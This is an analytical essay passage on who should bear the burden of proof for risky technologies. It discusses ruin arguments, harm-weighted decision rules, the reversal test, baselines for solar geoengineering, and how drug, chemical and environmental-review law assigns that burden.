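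Their reasoning starts from a gambler who repeatedly bets all her money on a game with a 60 per cent chance of doubling it and a 40 per cent chance of leaving her with nothing. Each round raises the average amount she holds by 20 per cent. After ten rounds the average is about six times what she started with, but only because of the rare case in which she wins every round, and she has a 99.4 per cent chance of having nothing left.

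Small risks add up across technologies, as they do across many gene-splicing experiments. If each new technology has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending civilisation, a thousand of them have about a 63 per cent chance of doing so. This is a good reason to limit total risk, and to be much stricter about small chances of ruin than about small chances of a local accident.

However, the risks do not always accumulate like this. If the first technology carries a 0.1 per cent risk and people learn enough from each one to halve the risk of the next, the total never reaches 0.2 per cent. The argument also requires a reason to think that a particular technology could cause ruin. Taleb and colleagues treat nuclear power as a mostly local danger but apply their principle to genetically modified crops, because these can spread and many countries depend on the same few plants.

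Conventional crops also spread and feed many countries. Taleb and colleagues answer that traditional breeders make gradual changes in particular places, so a mistake stays small, whereas modern companies introduce large changes across the world at once. That is a reason to introduce new crops slowly, but they have not yet given a mechanism by which a crop could ruin the world. Without one, their argument is close to the doomsday argument that Stich rejected.

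The benefit of golden rice is fairly specific. The rice has added genes that make it produce a substance the body turns into vitamin A, and a lack of that vitamin blinds hundreds of thousands of children each year. Philippine farmers had begun to grow it when a court stopped them in April 2024 because of doubts about its safety. Supporters of the ruling should be able to say which study would settle those doubts, because children will continue to lose their sight during the delay.

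Refusing a technology can also mean taking a risk repeatedly. Asteroids, natural pandemics and wars would threaten a society that stopped inventing things. Suppose these dangers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending civilisation each year, and a new technology would halve that chance but carries a one-off 1 per cent risk of ending civilisation. Refusing the technology then carries less cumulative risk for about the first 200 years, and more after that.

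## Which course counts as the baseline: solar geoengineering

Calculations of this kind treat a death a technology causes as no worse than one it could have prevented. Many people disagree, because they think causing harm is worse than failing to help. If they are right, there is a moral reason to be stricter about a technology's harms than its benefits, even when the probabilities and the numbers of deaths are equal.

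Stich illustrates the idea with a man whose neighbour owes a bookmaker $5,000. The bookmaker will have the neighbour shot unless he pays at once. It would be generous of the man to pay the debt, but most people would say he has no strong duty to do so. Suppose instead that the bookmaker asks the man to shoot the neighbour, and threatens to blow up the man's new $5,000 car if he refuses. He obviously must refuse. Keeping the neighbour alive costs the man $5,000 in both cases, but his duty is much stronger in the second.

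A harm-weighted rule counts the harm an action does more heavily than the good. In its extreme form, people ignore the good altogether. In a moderate form, they choose a weight w and act only if

good done > w × harm done.

Stich imagines a vaccination programme that would save 100,000 people but kill 1,000 others who would have lived without it. Anyone who gives a death caused by the programme less than 100 times the weight of a death it prevents would go ahead. If the programme would kill 50,000, only people who use a weight below 2 would go ahead, and Stich thinks a significant number of people would rather let nature take its course. Someone who accepts the first programme and rejects the second could be using any weight between 2 and 100.

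### The normal course of events

To apply such a rule, people must know which effects are harms. Stich's rough answer is that an action harms you if it leaves you worse off than you would have been in the normal course of events, which serves as the baseline. The baseline is obvious in the bookmaker cases, because people don't normally pay their neighbours' gambling debts or shoot them.

It is not obvious which course is normal for recombinant DNA research. Suppose the research will prevent many deaths and cause a few. If the normal course is that research continues, a ban harms the people it would have saved. If the normal course is that nobody does the research, a ban harms no one, and permission harms the people the research will kill. Stich thought both readings equally natural. In many other cases he preferred a moderate harm-weighted rule to simply adding up the consequences, but he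 concluded that the rule has no clear application here without a theory of which course is normal.

One possible theory is that the normal course is whatever would happen if the person deciding did nothing. A biologist who does nothing splices no genes, so any deaths from her experiments are harms she does. But the work goes on if a regulator does nothing, so he does harm if deaths follow from a ban. These baselines conflict, and the theory gives no baseline for a society that decides both what biologists may do and what regulators may forbid.

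### The reversal test

People may also favour the status quo just because they are used to it. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60 per cent preferred what they had, and only 6 per cent wanted the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with less reliable service, 58 per cent preferred what they had, and 6 per cent wanted the more reliable service. It is unlikely that each group just happened to have the service that suited it.

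Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way to detect this bias. Suppose somebody thinks that safely raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. She should then consider whether lowering it would be good. If she thinks that would be bad too, she has to explain why the present level is better than the levels just above and below it. Few of the values a quantity could take are better than those on either side, so Bostrom and Ord put the burden of proof on anyone who says that the present value is. Her failure to explain this would be a reason to suspect bias, but it wouldn't prove that the change would be good.

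They consider four ways to meet the burden:

- Evolution may have set the quantity at a good level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body.
- Changing may cost more than it gains, which could justify the United States in keeping its customary units.
- The change may risk a large loss for a small gain.
- The people who benefit may be people who would not otherwise exist, and some ethical views see no moral reason to create them.

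Bostrom and Ord think none of these succeeds as an objection to raising intelligence. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify the test and clarify what burden it imposes, and that they have missed a way to meet that burden. He also thinks the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose. By their own description, it is limited to quantities that can go up or down. A person who opposes making mirror bacteria cannot consider having fewer of them, because there are none.

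Nordmann objected to the whole procedure. People who want society to act on global warming have to produce evidence that the threat is real, but he complained that Bostrom and Ord require people who decline to prepare for an unknowable future to justify themselves. He compared this to the creationist's demand that biologists either prove evolution absolutely or accept creationism as an equal. Clarke thinks the comparison fails because creationists are trying to avoid overwhelming evidence for evolution, while opponents of enhancement have no comparable evidence for their position.

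Nordmann is right that nobody has to spend money or attention on enhancement merely because they cannot prove that human intelligence is at its best level. But the test applies only to people who have said that a change in either direction would be bad. Someone who says that she doesn't know, or that nobody can raise intelligence anyway, owes no explanation. The burden is therefore fair as a rule about what to believe, but it would be unfair to require that a technology go ahead whenever its opponents cannot explain their preference.

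Global warming also makes it hard to treat the present as the baseline, because the present climate will not last if people leave things as they are.

### Particles in the stratosphere

The most widely discussed kind of solar geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it would turn into tiny droplets that reflect a little sunlight back into space. Volcanoes sometimes have the same effect. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the planet cooled by up to about half a degree Celsius. The droplets fall out within a year or two, so the aircraft would have to keep replacing them.

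Volcanic eruptions and a wide range of climate models make it clear that spraying could begin to lower the average temperature within months, according to Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*. Emission cuts work far more slowly. The main promised benefit therefore has a natural precedent, which is more than Drexler could offer for his factories. The best-known fears are these:

- **Shifts in rainfall.** Nobody can change the temperature without also changing how water evaporates and falls. In some regions the models disagree about whether there would be more rain or less. Some of this uncertainty comes from chaotic variations in the climate, which better models will not remove.
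- **Damage to the ozone layer.** The droplets speed up reactions that destroy ozone, so more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.
- **A sudden stop.** The droplets would mask the effect of greenhouse gases without removing them. If the aircraft stopped after masking one degree of warming, most of that degree would return within a decade or two. The planet has recently been warming by about a quarter of a degree per decade.
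- **Weaker emission cuts.** Geoengineering was taboo for a long time because people typically saw it as a way to deter such cuts, the climate scientist Jessica Wan told O'Callaghan (2026), in *'It's extremely controversial'*.

Scientists understand the mechanisms behind the first three fears fairly well, even if they cannot say exactly how large the effects would be. The fourth is a prediction about politics. The opposite could happen, since people who hear that governments are considering such a drastic step might become more worried about warming. But critics can point to some evidence that the technology could tempt people to prolong the use of fossil fuels. *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies* (Hiar, 2026) reports that a former adviser to Donald Trump has suggested that research on the technology might provide a temporary lifeline for fossil fuels.

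### Three baselines

The figures below are invented and describe the yearly rainfall in one farming region that needs all the rain it can get.

| Climate | Rain per year |
|---|---|
| A world without warming | 1,000 mm |
| Today | 960 mm |
| 2080 with warming and no spraying | 850 mm |
| 2080 with warming and spraying | 920 mm |

The farmers in the sprayed world get 40 millimetres less rain than in today's climate, 80 less than in a world without warming, and 70 more than under the warming that scientists project. A critic who uses either of the first two baselines can require the sprayers to prove that farmers will not suffer, which the sprayers cannot do. A promoter who uses the third can require opponents to justify taking away 70 millimetres of the farmers' rain.

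If the only choice is whether to spray, projected warming is the right baseline, because not spraying would not give the farmers of 2080 today's climate. But a government that decides about spraying also decides about emissions. A man who pushes somebody into a river and then throws him a rope has helped him compared with letting him drown, but has still harmed him compared with leaving him on the bank. Similarly, what the large emitters owe these farmers should be measured against a world without warming. Today's climate is a useful baseline for telling the farmers how much they will have to adapt.

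Projected warming also depends on forecast emissions. Spraying looks more valuable if its promoter assumes that governments will hardly cut emissions, so it is reasonable to ask her for results under lower emissions too.

Even with the right baseline, some harms remain, because some people will be worse off with spraying than with warming. Suppose that spraying would save 600,000 lives a year but cause 200,000 other deaths, and that a rule counts harm four times as much as good. The 200,000 deaths then count as 800,000, so the rule forbids starting. If an earlier generation had already started, stopping would save 200,000 lives a year but cause 600,000 deaths, so the rule would forbid stopping too. These verdicts are consistent if it matters morally who does the harm. But the rule favors whatever people are already doing, so one generation would spray and another would not, even if they had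 the same values and evidence.

The reversal test gives less help to promoters than one might expect. Most opponents of spraying also think that further warming would be bad, so they seem to believe that the present temperature is the best one. In fact many of them would like a cooler planet but want to get there by cutting emissions. They object to the particles, so sulphur in the air is a better quantity to test. In 2020, shipping rules cut the sulphur allowed in most ship fuel from 3.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent in order to reduce deadly air pollution, and the planet lost a little of the cooling that the pollution had provided. Someone who welcomed that change and opposes spraying thinks that less sulphur is better, and has nothing further to explain. (The two cases are not quite alike, because sulphur from ships stays low in the air, where people breathe it.)

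Bostrom and Ord also have a double reversal test, which separates two meanings of "status quo": the present value of a quantity, and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. They imagine a poison in the water supply that would lower everyone's intelligence, and a permanent therapy that raises intelligence by just enough to offset it. Years later the poison disappears, so intelligence will rise above the old level. Nobody would put the poison back to prevent this, so people must think that higher intelligence is good, and they should have wanted the therapy even without the poison. Nordmann admitted that his main criticism does not apply straightforwardly to this version.

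The two meanings already differ for the climate, since keeping today's temperature requires an intervention. In the double reversal test, greenhouse gases correspond to the poison and the sprayed particles to the therapy. But if engineers later removed the extra greenhouse gases, people would want the spraying to stop, because the planet would otherwise become too cold. The test therefore gives no reason to spray in a world without warming, and the case for spraying depends entirely on the warming it would offset.

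### Deaths from heat and cold

Harding, Vecchi and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality*, used projected warming as the baseline for comparing deaths. With a detailed climate model, they simulated a world with twice as much carbon dioxide in the air, which was 2.5 degrees warmer. They then simulated the same world with 1.7 per cent less sunlight, which made it 2.2 degrees cooler. The team took the relationship between temperature and deaths found in records from 40 countries and applied it to 24,378 regions, using projections of population and income for 2080 and assuming that people would adapt to whichever climate they lived in.

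Each degree of cooling prevented more than 400,000 deaths a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.2 million additional deaths to 2.7 million fewer. Cooling lowered the death rate for 65 per cent of the world's people and raised it for 35 per cent. For each degree, it prevented 4 deaths a year per 100,000 people in Delhi but caused 14 in Boston, where cold is the greater danger. These are central estimates, and cooling could instead raise deaths in Delhi or lower them in Boston.

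The team compared this with an earlier estimate that sulphur particles would cause 26,000 deaths a year for each degree of cooling, through air pollution and ultraviolet light. After adjusting for the different populations in the two studies, the best estimate of the benefit was about 13 times that of the harm. But the estimates are so uncertain that the probability that the benefit exceeds the harm was only 61 per cent.

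A 61 per cent probability would be enough to win an ordinary civil suit, but it would not meet the "clear and convincing" standard that the Supreme Court required before Texas could commit Addington to hospital. However, people who care about average outcomes would also notice that the possible gain in lives is larger than the possible loss.

A second model gave less favourable results. It simulated sulphur dioxide released at four latitudes, which is more realistic, and cooled the tropics less. For the 2050s, each degree of cooling prevented only about 0.1 deaths per 100,000 people. Once the team included pollution and ultraviolet light, the central estimate for the 2040s was 2 additional deaths per 100,000 for each degree. By the end of the century it was 8 fewer deaths, so even the direction of the effect depends on the model and the decade.

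Harding and colleagues also compared spraying with emission cuts that produce the same average cooling. They found no evidence that spraying prevents fewer deaths per degree of cooling. It may prevent slightly more, partly because it cools the tropics more than emission cuts do and the poles less. This comparison covers only deaths from heat and cold. Unlike spraying, emission cuts also slow ocean acidification.

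The study leaves out much of what people argue about, including deaths from changed rainfall, failed harvests, a sudden stop to spraying, conflict between states and weaker emission cuts. Some of the missing effects could favour spraying, such as fewer crop failures from extreme heat. The main model also dimmed the sun instead of simulating particles, and the team estimated deaths from temperature without accounting for humidity. Harding and colleagues caution that a favourable ratio is not enough to justify deployment. The study is therefore a good reason to doubt that the direct harms of sulphur are the main issue, but it is weak evidence that spraying would save lives overall.

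### The lesser evil

In January 2022 a group of scholars proposed an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. Hundreds of researchers signed the proposal, which called for an end to public funding for research in the field (Heatmap News, *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026). The organisers also wanted governments to ban outdoor experiments, refuse patents and oppose deployment. They argued that scientists do not understand the risks well, that hopes of a quick fix would weaken emission cuts, and that no existing institution could control the technology fairly.

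Promoters of solar geoengineering can't answer the argument about control with experiments alone. Even if scientists knew every physical effect of spraying, India and Russia might still want different temperatures. Promoters would have to explain how governments would choose a temperature, who could stop the aircraft, and who would pay people who lost out. It seems fair to require this before deployment.

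The demand to end public funding is harder to defend, because ending it would keep researchers with no commercial stake from gathering evidence. Companies could continue with private money, and governments would have to judge their claims without independent tests. Opponents who place the burden of proof on promoters therefore have good reason to want independent researchers to share the burden of production.

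Supporters of research often rely on a "lesser evil" argument. Governments should cut emissions but have largely failed to. If they keep failing, people may one day have to choose between a climate catastrophe and spraying. Spraying would be less bad, so scientists should prepare it now.

Gardiner, the philosopher who proposed strict conditions for choosing the option with the best worst case, objected to this argument in 2010. He thought it obscures the moral failure that would create the choice. It treats continued emissions like a natural disaster, though the people making the argument belong to the societies that could reduce those emissions. People may be right to choose a lesser evil and still be to blame for making it necessary. If we expect to leave our descendants in such a terrible position, we probably owe them much more than a research programme, including money to help them adapt.

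This is an objection to using projected warming as the only baseline. It shows that people who promote spraying without also working for emission cuts and compensation have left out most of what they owe, but not that spraying would be worse than the catastrophe. A labourer in Delhi who had no part in the failure might reasonably care more about surviving the heat than about who was to blame for it.

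Some supporters of solar geoengineering research do not want anyone to spray aerosols. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) opposes bans so that researchers can reveal the technologies' bad features as well as their good ones. Much of this work needs no outdoor experiments. For example, *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection* (Zarakas, Chay and colleagues, 2026) provides detailed regional versions of climate simulations so that others can study how spraying would affect particular places.

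Another common argument is that someone may spray anyway, so others need to understand the effects. The baseline would then be a world in which a careless actor sprays, instead of one in which nobody does. But the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature. That weakens the argument for the case of a lone billionaire, though a group of large states could still act without everyone else's consent.

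### A Swedish balloon, a startup and several bans

Researchers at Harvard planned to release a kilogram or two of chalk-like dust from a balloon in the stratosphere and measure how it spread and reflected light. In 2021 they wanted to test the balloon's equipment in northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents indigenous people of the region, objected along with environmental groups, and the Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that was to launch the balloon, called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024. (David Keith, one of the leading scientists behind it, is also a co-author of the study of heat deaths.)

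The Saami Council objected to the project's purpose and to the lack of consultation, not to any danger from the equipment. The researchers had been ready to show that their balloon was safe, but their opponents were asking whether anyone should develop the technology at all.

In 2025, by contrast, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed about £57 million to a climate-cooling programme that includes small outdoor experiments. It required teams to assess the environmental effects and consult local people before experimenting outdoors. In the planned stratospheric experiment, a balloon would carry tiny samples of mineral dust and bring them back without releasing them. Britain is also funding research on a fleet of about 5,000 spacecraft that would block 1 per cent of sunlight (Villellas, 2026, *The UK is funding research on a planetary sunshade of 5,000 spacecraft*).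 The fleet's backers say it is 20 to 40 years away.

Private companies are already pursuing solar geoengineering. Make Sunsets, an American startup, releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. According to *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026), the company had enough cash in December 2026 to last 13 more months. Stardust, a more ambitious company, has raised $75 million to develop its own reflective particles and hopes to sell to governments (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Like a drug company, Stardust would profit from favourable test results, so governments have the same reason to make it register its tests in advance and publish them all.

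In 2024, Tennessee banned the intentional release of substances to alter the weather or sunlight, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Some supporters of such laws believe that aircraft already spray the public in secret. A campaign called the GeoFight has used lawsuits, donations and social media to turn opinion against sunlight-reflecting technologies (Hiar, 2026, *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification*). Alaskans, however, have been moving away from a ban and towards permits with close oversight, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026).

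The bans depend on what the person releasing a substance intends. A coal-fired power station may be permitted to emit thousands of tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, while a researcher who releases a kilogram to study cooling breaks the law. Intention can be a fair reason for extra scrutiny, because a deliberate release may be the first step towards a much larger one. But a permanent ban is closer to a final verdict than to a burden of proof, because it doesn't specify what evidence would lift it.

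Opinion elsewhere has shifted towards research. The United Nations now acknowledges that limiting warming to 1.5 degrees is out of reach, and in October 2026 more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on climate intervention. Heatmap News found them still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Two former officials said in Hiar (2026), *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*, that policymakers in the United States and the European Union are considering the technology but will not yet say so in public. No international rule assigns the burden of proof. According to Lazard, the UN Environment Assembly has received two proposed resolutions on solar geoengineering and adopted neither.

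### What a small test should have to prove

A test that releases a kilogram of sulphur dioxide would do almost no direct harm. Cooling the planet by one degree would take very roughly 10 million tonnes a year. If that caused 26,000 deaths, the estimate Harding and colleagues used, and deaths rose in proportion to the amount released, a kilogram would have about a 1 in 400,000 chance of causing one death. Judged by its direct effects, the test should face no stricter rules than other releases of the same gas.

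Critics worry more about what a test could lead to than about the test itself. Suppose that a successful test raised the chance of a reckless deployment by one percentage point, and that such a deployment would kill a million people. The expected loss would be 10,000 lives, far more than the gas released in the test could cause. But a test could also reveal a flaw and make deployment less likely. Critics therefore have to explain why a test would, on balance, make reckless deployment more likely, for instance because the company running it has investors who expect a return. Rules can weaken the link between testing and deployment by requiring publication of bad results and a separate decision before any larger test.

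Requiring a small test to meet the full burden of proof for deployment would also be circular, because promoters would need to show that spraying is safe before they could collect some of the evidence about whether it is. Option value is therefore a reason to allow small tests, as long as people remain free to stop after them.

But passing a small test should count for little. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* divides the research into phases, with a decision point between each. Small outdoor experiments would take 4 to 8 years and cost $70 million to $150 million. Reflective estimates that they would remove about 25 per cent of the uncertainty about how well the particles cool. Larger experiments on how particles spread around the world could cost more than $1 billion and reduce that uncertainty by about 66 per cent. Neither percentage covers uncertainty about monsoons, harvests or whether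 governments would keep emissions falling.

Kushnir (2026) argues in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision would need. Better instruments would make early tests more informative, and would help opponents detect harm as much as they would help promoters demonstrate cooling. But they cannot measure how rainfall responds to spraying until there is enough spraying to affect rainfall.

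In the roadmap's last phase, "monitored cooling", scientists would compare the real effects with their predictions. Average temperatures vary by a tenth of a degree or more from year to year, and regional rainfall varies much more, so the cooling would have to be substantial and last for years before anyone could separate its effects from ordinary weather. By then, farmers in some regions might already have lost crops, and a sudden stop could also do harm. Whoever proposes that phase should carry the burden of proof for full deployment, including a plan for compensation and a safe way to stop, even if they call it an experiment.

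## How laws and people assign the burden in practice

No international rule says who must prove what about solar geoengineering, but drugs, chemicals and public works have had such rules for decades.

| Rule | Who must show what | If the evidence is too thin |
|---|---|---|
| US drug approval since 1962 | The maker must show that the drug is safe and effective. | The drug stays off the market. |
| EU registration of chemicals | The company must supply safety data. | Without the data, the company may not sell. |
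| EU restriction of a chemical | The authorities must show an unacceptable risk. | Sales continue. |
| EU authorisation of the most hazardous chemicals | The company must show adequate control of the risk, or benefits that outweigh it and no suitable alternative. | The use stops. |
| EU precautionary bans | The authorities must have scientific evidence of a risk, but not conclusive proof. | A ban based on conjecture is unlawful. |
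| US environmental review | The agency must describe reasonably foreseeable effects. | The project may still go ahead. |

### Drugs and proof of benefit

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic containing a poisonous solvent that killed more than 100 people. The company had tested the drug's flavour but not its toxicity. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object in time, usually within 60 days, the company could start selling, so a drug could go on sale without the FDA deciding that it was safe.

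Congress reversed this default in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Since then, nobody may sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and the maker must provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug works. Evidence of effectiveness matters to safety decisions because nearly every drug harms somebody, and a regulator cannot judge how much harm is acceptable without knowing how much good the drug does.

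The FDA then reviewed the drugs it had cleared since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 its reviewers had found 2,225 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 still undecided. Doctors had been prescribing some of the ineffective ones for decades. However, the economist Sam Peltzman pointed out in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half after 1962. The fall had begun before the law changed, so it is hard to say how much of it the law caused.

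The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials, although since 1997 the law has let it accept one with supporting evidence. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 2.5 per cent chance of beating a placebo in one trial, and so a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two. If a useful drug has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding in each trial, it has a 19 per cent chance of failing at least one. Requiring two successes is therefore much more likely to keep out a useful drug than to let through a useless one. For some deadly diseases, the FDA accepts weaker evidence, such as shrinking tumours, and asks for confirmation after approval. That makes sense if those patients would be harmed more by missing out on a useful drug.

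European law has also required evidence of benefit. Under a 1965 directive, described in a court judgment on BAILII, authorities had to refuse a medicine if it proved harmful in normal use, if it lacked effectiveness, or if the applicant had not substantiated its effectiveness well enough. Doubt about the benefit therefore counted against the applicant.

### Chemicals and three different burdens

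Until 2007, European law required safety tests mainly for chemicals that entered the market after September 1981. About 100,000 older ones stayed on sale, mostly with little testing, which gave companies a reason to keep using them rather than invent safer replacements.

The REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, ended this advantage. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical each year must register it and supply data, with more data required at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. This is a burden of production, which a company can meet even with data that show a hazard. The authorities must then show that the risk is unacceptable before they restrict the chemical. The burden of proof moves to the company only for chemicals on a special list, such as some that cause cancer. European pesticide law is stricter, because the applicant must establish that the active substance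 does not harm human or animal health.

Asbestos regulation in the United States shows how much a regulator may have to prove when it bears the burden of proof. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most asbestos products in 1989, after decades of evidence that the fibres kill people. An appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that less burdensome measures would be inadequate. Congress removed that requirement in 2016, and in 2024 the agency banned the one type of asbestos that companies still imported.

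### Pfizer and the purely hypothetical risk

In December 1998 the European Union banned four antibiotics that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, one of the four, asked a European court to annul the ban.

Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, explains that the evidence was mixed. Danish scientists had warned about virginiamycin but conceded it posed no acute threat in Denmark, where doctors did not yet treat people with antibiotics of the same class. The EU's own scientific committee concluded that the Danish data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats as new evidence that resistance could spread, but the committee said it added nothing new.

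The court upheld the ban in 2002. It held that a preventive measure may not rest on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified", but that the authorities need not wait for conclusive proof, because the harm might happen first. They could also depart from their scientific committee's opinion if they gave reasons of at least the same scientific quality. The court noted that resistance is virtually irreversible. It left the EU's political institutions, rather than its scientific advisers, to decide how much risk society should accept.

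This is close to requiring a mechanism. The court accepted that nobody knew how often resistance would spread from farms to patients, but officials had studies suggesting that it could. Once they had such evidence, the court would overturn their conclusion only for a manifest error, so in practice Pfizer also carried a heavy burden. A government could sensibly apply the same minimum to benefits and refuse to subsidise a technology whose promised benefits are only conjecture.

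### Worst cases in environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act, the law behind NIH's review of gene splicing, requires American agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions. In 1978 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) issued rules on what to do when important information was missing. An agency had to obtain the information unless the cost was "exorbitant" or nobody knew how to get it. If either exception applied, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it then went ahead, it had to publish a "worst case analysis" and say how likely the worst case was.

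Supporters of the rule thought this was the least an agency could do. *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* argued that an agency that cannot find out the effects of a project, or will not pay to, should at least look at the worst that might happen before going ahead. CEQ came to think that the requirement would "breed endless hypothesis and speculation", as it put it in the Federal Register (1986), and withdrew it. The new rule gave an agency with missing information four tasks:

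1. Say that the information is missing.
2. Explain why it matters.
3. Summarise the credible scientific evidence, including responsible opposing views.
4. Evaluate the effects by methods that scientists generally accept.

Agencies still had to consider improbable catastrophes if the analysis was based on credible scientific evidence and not on pure conjecture, but they no longer had to state how likely those catastrophes were.

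Weiss, in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, describes the change as replacing worst case analysis with a probability threshold. CEQ had denied that it was setting such a threshold. In its view, missing information triggered the duty, and credibility was a standard for the evidence. Under that reading, an agency would have to consider a dam collapse that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening but that engineers understand well, whereas a probability threshold might exclude it. In 1989 the Supreme Court accepted the new rule and held that the Act does not require a worst case analysis.

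The 1986 provision on catastrophes lasted until 2025. In January of that year, President Trump revoked the order under which CEQ had issued its rules. CEQ concluded that it might lack the authority to bind other agencies and removed all its regulations, effective that April. It made the removal final in January 2026 in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). No government-wide regulation now requires agencies to consider improbable catastrophes, though the Act still requires them to describe "reasonably foreseeable" effects.

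Agencies also have a lighter burden of production. According to *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Scarlett, 2025), they need to do new research only if it is essential to choosing among the options and the cost and time are "not unreasonable", a much lower limit than "exorbitant". Martin and Perls (2025) add in *Decoding Agencies' New NEPA Procedures* that the model procedures CEQ drafted in April 2025 left out "unique or unknown risks" as a factor in deciding how thorough a review should be. In May the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies "substantial deference", which makes it harder to win a case claiming that an agency ignored an unlikely disaster.

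Practice still varies among agencies. Under the Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), unknown risks remain a reason to deny a project the exemption from detailed review that routine actions receive.

The old rule was lopsided because it required agencies to consider a worst case but not a best case. This may not have mattered much, since an agency that wants to build something will usually describe the benefits anyway. Amendments in 2023 corrected a different imbalance by requiring agencies to analyse the environmental harm of not going ahead. A forest agency deciding whether to thin trees, for example, has to consider the fires that thinning might prevent. But the Act has never set a burden of proof, so an agency may describe a terrible harm and still approve the project.

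### Burdens on those who restrict

In 2004 the philosopher Max More proposed a "proactionary principle" as a rival to the precautionary principle. He argued that the freedom to innovate is so valuable that people who propose restrictions should carry the burden of proof. In his view, they should count the benefits a restriction would prevent and judge natural risks by the same standards as technological ones.

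More's demand for a full count of costs and benefits is even-handed, but his burden of proof favours the technology, which goes ahead when the evidence is balanced. He defends this on grounds of liberty, which is a fairly good reason when an inventor risks only her own life. It is a weaker reason when she risks her neighbours' lives, because they have an equal claim to run their own affairs and have not agreed to the risk.

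The milder "innovation principle" would have officials take full account of the impact on innovation whenever they consider precautionary legislation. In 2013 the heads of twelve large companies, several of them makers of chemicals or drugs, asked the European Union's leaders to adopt it. The principle creates a duty to examine effects rather than a burden of proof. That duty is reasonable but limited, because some innovations, such as a new flavour of cigarette, may not benefit people. An even-handed version would have officials consider what people would lose if the product never arrived.

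In *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, Stirling (2016) thinks the dispute between precaution and innovation is mostly a misunderstanding. Technologies can develop in many directions, so doubts about one direction help the alternatives. He would apply precaution to every option, including doing nothing, and examine claimed benefits as closely as alleged risks. He also warns that established industries are the most likely to capture their regulators.

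Stirling's precaution starts with a preference for health and the environment over commercial and other sectional interests. That preference could support a new technology as easily as block one. A company that sells a malaria vaccine has a commercial interest in early approval, but early approval could also protect children who might otherwise catch malaria.

### Who can get the evidence most cheaply

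Whatever the rule for ties, somebody has to pay for the tests. The law and economics scholars Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier argued in 1997 that a court should consider which party can produce the evidence more cheaply. Suppose a company can test its new solvent for $1 million because it has the recipe, the samples and a laboratory, while a campaign group would have to spend $4 million to learn the same thing. If the test is worth doing, having the company do it saves $3 million. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg made a related point in her *Schaffer* dissent. She would have put the burden on the schools partly because they had better access to the relevant information.

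Promoters usually understand their product best, so they can usually produce evidence about it more easily than others can. This is a reason to place the burden of production on them for claims of benefit as well as harm. However, others can collect some evidence more easily. A health service with millions of patient records can detect a rare side effect that no company's trial would be large enough to find. Public laboratories were better placed than the makers of spray cans to measure ozone over Antarctica.

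A company may be able to gather evidence about its product most cheaply, but it may also have the strongest motive to distort it. Regulators can address this by making the company pay for tests that an independent laboratory runs. They also have to keep the cost of testing in proportion to what the product earns. A company would drop a solvent that earns $200,000 rather than pay $1 million to test it, even if the solvent were perfectly safe. This is one reason REACH requires less data on chemicals that companies make in small amounts.

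None of this settles who should lose if the test is inconclusive. The argument based on ease of testing is of little help with mirror bacteria, because nobody can safely run the decisive test.

### What buyers can test

People who defend asking for proof of safety but not of benefit often argue that customers already test the benefit. If a weedkiller does not kill weeds, farmers stop buying it. Since around 1980 the EPA has generally not asked for data on how well farm pesticides work. It still asks for this data when a product claims to control germs that threaten human health, because a hospital cannot see whether a disinfectant has killed the bacteria on a table.

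Buyers are much worse at testing for harms to other people. Suppose a weedkiller saves a farmer $50 an acre but does $80 of damage to a fishery downstream. The farmer will buy it every year, and its sales will not reflect the damage to the fishery. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this as a typical pattern, in which the benefits of an innovation are immediate and go to particular people, while the harms are delayed and spread over many.

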